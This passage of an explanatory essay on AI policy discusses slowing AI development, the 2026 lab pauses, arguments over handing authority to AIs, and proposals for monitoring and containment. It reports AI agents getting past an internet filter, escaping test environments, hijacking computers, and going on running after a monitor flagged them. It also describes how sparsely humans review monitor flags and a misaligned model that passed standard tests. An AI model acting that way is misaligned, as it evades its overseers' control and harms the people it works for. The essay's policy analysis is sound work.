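American voters are more sympathetic. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, though many people who want AI to slow down may not want a ban. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a strong law, Democrats would need up to 40 more representatives and 11 more senators to override him, even if they all voted together.

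The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it. It proposes waiting until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay that long would need much the same enforcement as a ban, though governments might find it easier to accept because it has an end date.

### Slowing down

Amodei asked for less in his September essay, writing that companies should improve AI slowly enough "that risk prevention has time to keep up". He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable system behaving like the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months misaligned agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions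 of dollars of harm.

Many employees of AI companies had already signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement asking governments to act. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir saved on GitHub as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July has 1,134 entries, nearly a quarter of them anonymous.

Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether companies follow the safety practices they claim to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. This restriction may make an agreement with China harder to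 reach, because China would be slowing down alongside a rival that is trying to hold it back. Wiblin thinks tighter export controls would instead strengthen America's position in negotiating a treaty.

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He would use it for alignment, interpretability, testing and more careful day-to-day operations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that dangerous AI is two years away at the present pace and that the necessary safety research will take five. Halving the pace delays the danger to four years, which is still too soon. If companies also move enough staff to safety research to make it one and a half times as fast, the research takes three years and four months and finishes in time. But if the research would otherwise have taken twenty years, a slowdown of this size would not be enough, even with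 the extra staff.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that time and care will be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Amodei has to assume that running a company very well, with moderate caution, can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But careful people would still miss the errors that worry Wentworth, and extra time would do little about them unless researchers spent it learning how these systems work.

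People also disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Outside evaluators would help only if they could see enough evidence and publish what they saw. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the research organisation Apollo Research, most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the most extensive independent assessment so far, which also dropped a planned check on how much computing power went to safety.

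Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, assessed the employees' statement and were more cautious about slowing down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest first deciding what level of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a company exceeded that level, governments would encourage it to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that even this policy's benefits would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation, so they recommend preparations that would be useful anyway, such as better ways to verify an international agreement.

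### What the pauses of 2026 show

In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got past a filter that restricted its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

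Anthropic's delay came later and wasn't a response to an accident. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

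OpenAI stopped valuable work because it doubted its control over its own models, and Anthropic slowed down without a new accident forcing it to. These decisions are evidence that developers can show some restraint despite competition.

But the pauses were short compared with what Amodei says is necessary. It would take nearly nine six-week delays to gain one year. Anthropic overlooked its own models' break-ins for at least twelve weeks, much longer than the 14-day wait. Both companies decided for themselves when it was safe to continue.

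Anthropic has also weakened its promise to stop. The latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer commits it to slow or halt on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, raised this change with Amodei. Amodei replied with a list of the company's costly decisions, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. In June, Anthropic argued that a company that slows down alone only changes who is in front. It wanted a global arrangement in which everyone could verify that the others had stopped too, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports.

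Holding back a release may not reduce the danger much. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. However, Apollo's researchers note that the year's loss-of-control incidents all began with AI that companies were running internally. A developer may still be using an unreleased model to write code and run experiments.

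The pauses therefore show that developers will stop for weeks when they see a particular problem. To guard against problems nobody has seen, a company would have to stay paused while its tests looked good and its rivals caught up, and none has yet done so.

### Handing over

Other people think humans may eventually do better by letting AIs take charge, a view critics call "handoverism". *Types of Handoff to AIs* separates two things this can mean. In a decision handoff, people let AIs make the big decisions. In a trust handoff, people depend on AIs that could do them enormous harm if they wanted to. A trust handoff can happen without a decision handoff. For example, a scheming AI might obey orders for months while executives and politicians argue over what those orders should be, even though it could already overpower them.

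The case for handing over begins with dangers outside the company, such as a rival developer about to lose control of its own AI. If an AI has to wait while humans work out what is happening, it may act too late, as *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* explains. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AIs under close human supervision would fail to deal with such a danger 30% of the time, and AIs acting freely only 10% of the time. Suppose also that supervision would stop any treachery, while a treacherous AI acting freely would certainly cause a catastrophe. If the chance of treachery is *t*, the risk after a handover is

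*t* + (1 − *t*) × 0.1

The risk is 19% when *t* is 10%, which makes handing over safer, and 37% when *t* is 30%, which makes keeping control safer. The two options are equally risky when *t* is about 22%. Developers would have to know whether *t* was above or below that value, and the capability gap makes *t* especially hard to estimate.

Handing over would also be hard to undo, because decision-makers could lose their skills, just as researchers who delegate their work might. A reader commenting on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that decision-makers may not notice this loss, because they can still sound competent when they review an AI's work. If the AIs do well, keeping humans in practice will look like a waste of money, but people who might want control back would have to keep practising anyway.

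The dispute became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei believed humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic disputed it and said it trains Claude to preserve human control. Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender free will to AI "absurd". In a reply reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He argued that people should not give up legitimacy or the right to govern themselves, even if an autocrat governed more efficiently.

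According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Jan Leike also rejected what the policy writer Dean Ball had called a "silent consensus" in favour of handing over. Some of Amodei's older remarks are harder to reconcile with his denial. unwire.hk's *Anthropic CEO 否認要 AI 接管人類意志 批同行自動化路線無異* (2026) reports that he predicted in 2024 that AI systems would become leaders who give instructions to people, and that in February 2026 he said he would want AI to handle some matters of life or safety. But the first remark was a prediction rather than a recommendation, and letting AI handle an emergency is different from letting it govern. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements.

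Amodei distinguishes governing from doing a job. An AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug from start to finish doesn't rule anyone. He makes an exception for building better AI, which might advance faster than people could control. In early November, Anthropic had said it doesn't expect that Claude could safely build one frontier model after another "fully autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding". This matters because Anthropic already has Claude write most of its code. But the statement doesn't specify how much supervision is meaningful, and unwire.hk notes that Amodei hasn't said where the limit lies.

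Apollo's researchers warned two days before the Axios report that companies could cross such a limit without anyone choosing to. They divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. AIs already do most of the work. Humans still make the most consequential decisions, but they review very little. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. From the rate of flags, Apollo's team estimate that people read one in every one or two million of all records, flagged or not. Reading so few could be reasonable if the monitors rarely missed anything serious, but it gives people little chance of finding out whether they do.

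There is strong pressure to review even less. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a human, so a session without the waiting would take a fifth of the time. People are also slow, by an agent's standards, to act on an alarm. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

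Apollo's team wants governments to require companies to measure how far this has gone. Companies could plant faults in agents' work and count how many get past the AI monitors and human reviewers, much as American airport security tests screeners by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray displays. Developers have already let outsiders test some of their AI monitors this way, but nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers.

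### Keeping control

Rival executives have said they want humans to stay in charge. Sam Altman of OpenAI said people would be reluctant to accept even a cure for cancer if it meant losing all control over their future. Amodei complained that some of his competitors talk about human control while selling products that automate as much as Anthropic's. Wanting to keep control is not enough, and two other proposals describe in more detail how people might do it.

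Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, suggests using aligned AIs to monitor and control misaligned ones. As Mowshowitz describes the proposal, the aligned AIs would stay far enough ahead to keep any misaligned AI from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks people will fail at this on the current path and quickly lose control.

If misaligned AIs stayed below that level, their failures would be recoverable, which answers the most serious part of Wentworth's objection. However, people would have to know which AIs were aligned. Apollo's team reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. If people mistook such a model for one of the guardians, it would be among the most capable AIs in the world. Mowshowitz adds that the plan needs a limit on the rate of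 progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. So Barak's plan would work only if people could also slow development down.

Mustafa Suleyman, who became head of Microsoft's AI division in 2024, argues that containment has to come before alignment because people can't steer a system they can't keep within limits. Containment has the advantage that it doesn't depend on reading an AI's motives correctly. But it is a form of what Carlsmith calls option control, so it also has to deal with routes to power that humans could not have thought of. In 2026, agents that were far from superintelligent repeatedly got out of test environments designed to hold them.

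The containment proposal is safest as a condition that developers must meet before they build a more capable system. If nobody can show that containment would work on a superintelligence, nobody may build one, which amounts to a halt. If developers go ahead because their containment has worked so far, they are relying on a barrier that has never been tested against something much cleverer than the people who designed it. Once a superintelligence exists, the brittleness argument still holds against both Suleyman's proposal and Barak's, but they could make the systems that come before it considerably safer.

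### Does every plan end in handover?

As far as Mowshowitz can tell, every plan to build superintelligence either hands control to AIs, does something worse, or is too unstable to last. The only alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. He thinks that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan to offer.

Competition is much of what makes the claim persuasive. A company, army or government that waits for human approval will be slower than one that doesn't. If the slower ones lose, the remaining ones will be those that let AIs decide. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon has similarly observed that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal.

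This pressure exists only while rivals are free to stop checking, and laws sometimes remove such freedoms. Airlines could save money by skipping inspections, but regulators don't let them. A defender of human control could therefore say that the plan is unstable without enforcement but might last with it. Mowshowitz's own alternative, a ban on superintelligence, is also unstable without enforcement, because companies and states would be tempted to break it for the same reasons.

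A halt would be easier to enforce, though, than a requirement that people understand the AI decisions they approve. Inspectors can look for large data centres and count chips, but it is much harder to check whether someone understood a decision or merely clicked a button. Under a halt, there would also be no superintelligence helping someone to evade the inspectors.

Amodei's hope for democratic control is open to a similar objection. Voters and legislatures could keep the final say and still depend on AIs to tell them what is happening, what their options are and whether anyone has carried out their orders. Their authority would be real only if they had some way to discover that an AI's advice was wrong, and they could lose that if the AIs were far more capable than they were.

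Mowshowitz's claim is therefore convincing about superintelligence under unrestrained competition, but less so where governments can enforce limits. He is judging the plans he has seen and has not proved that no better one exists. He has asked for someone to come up with one.
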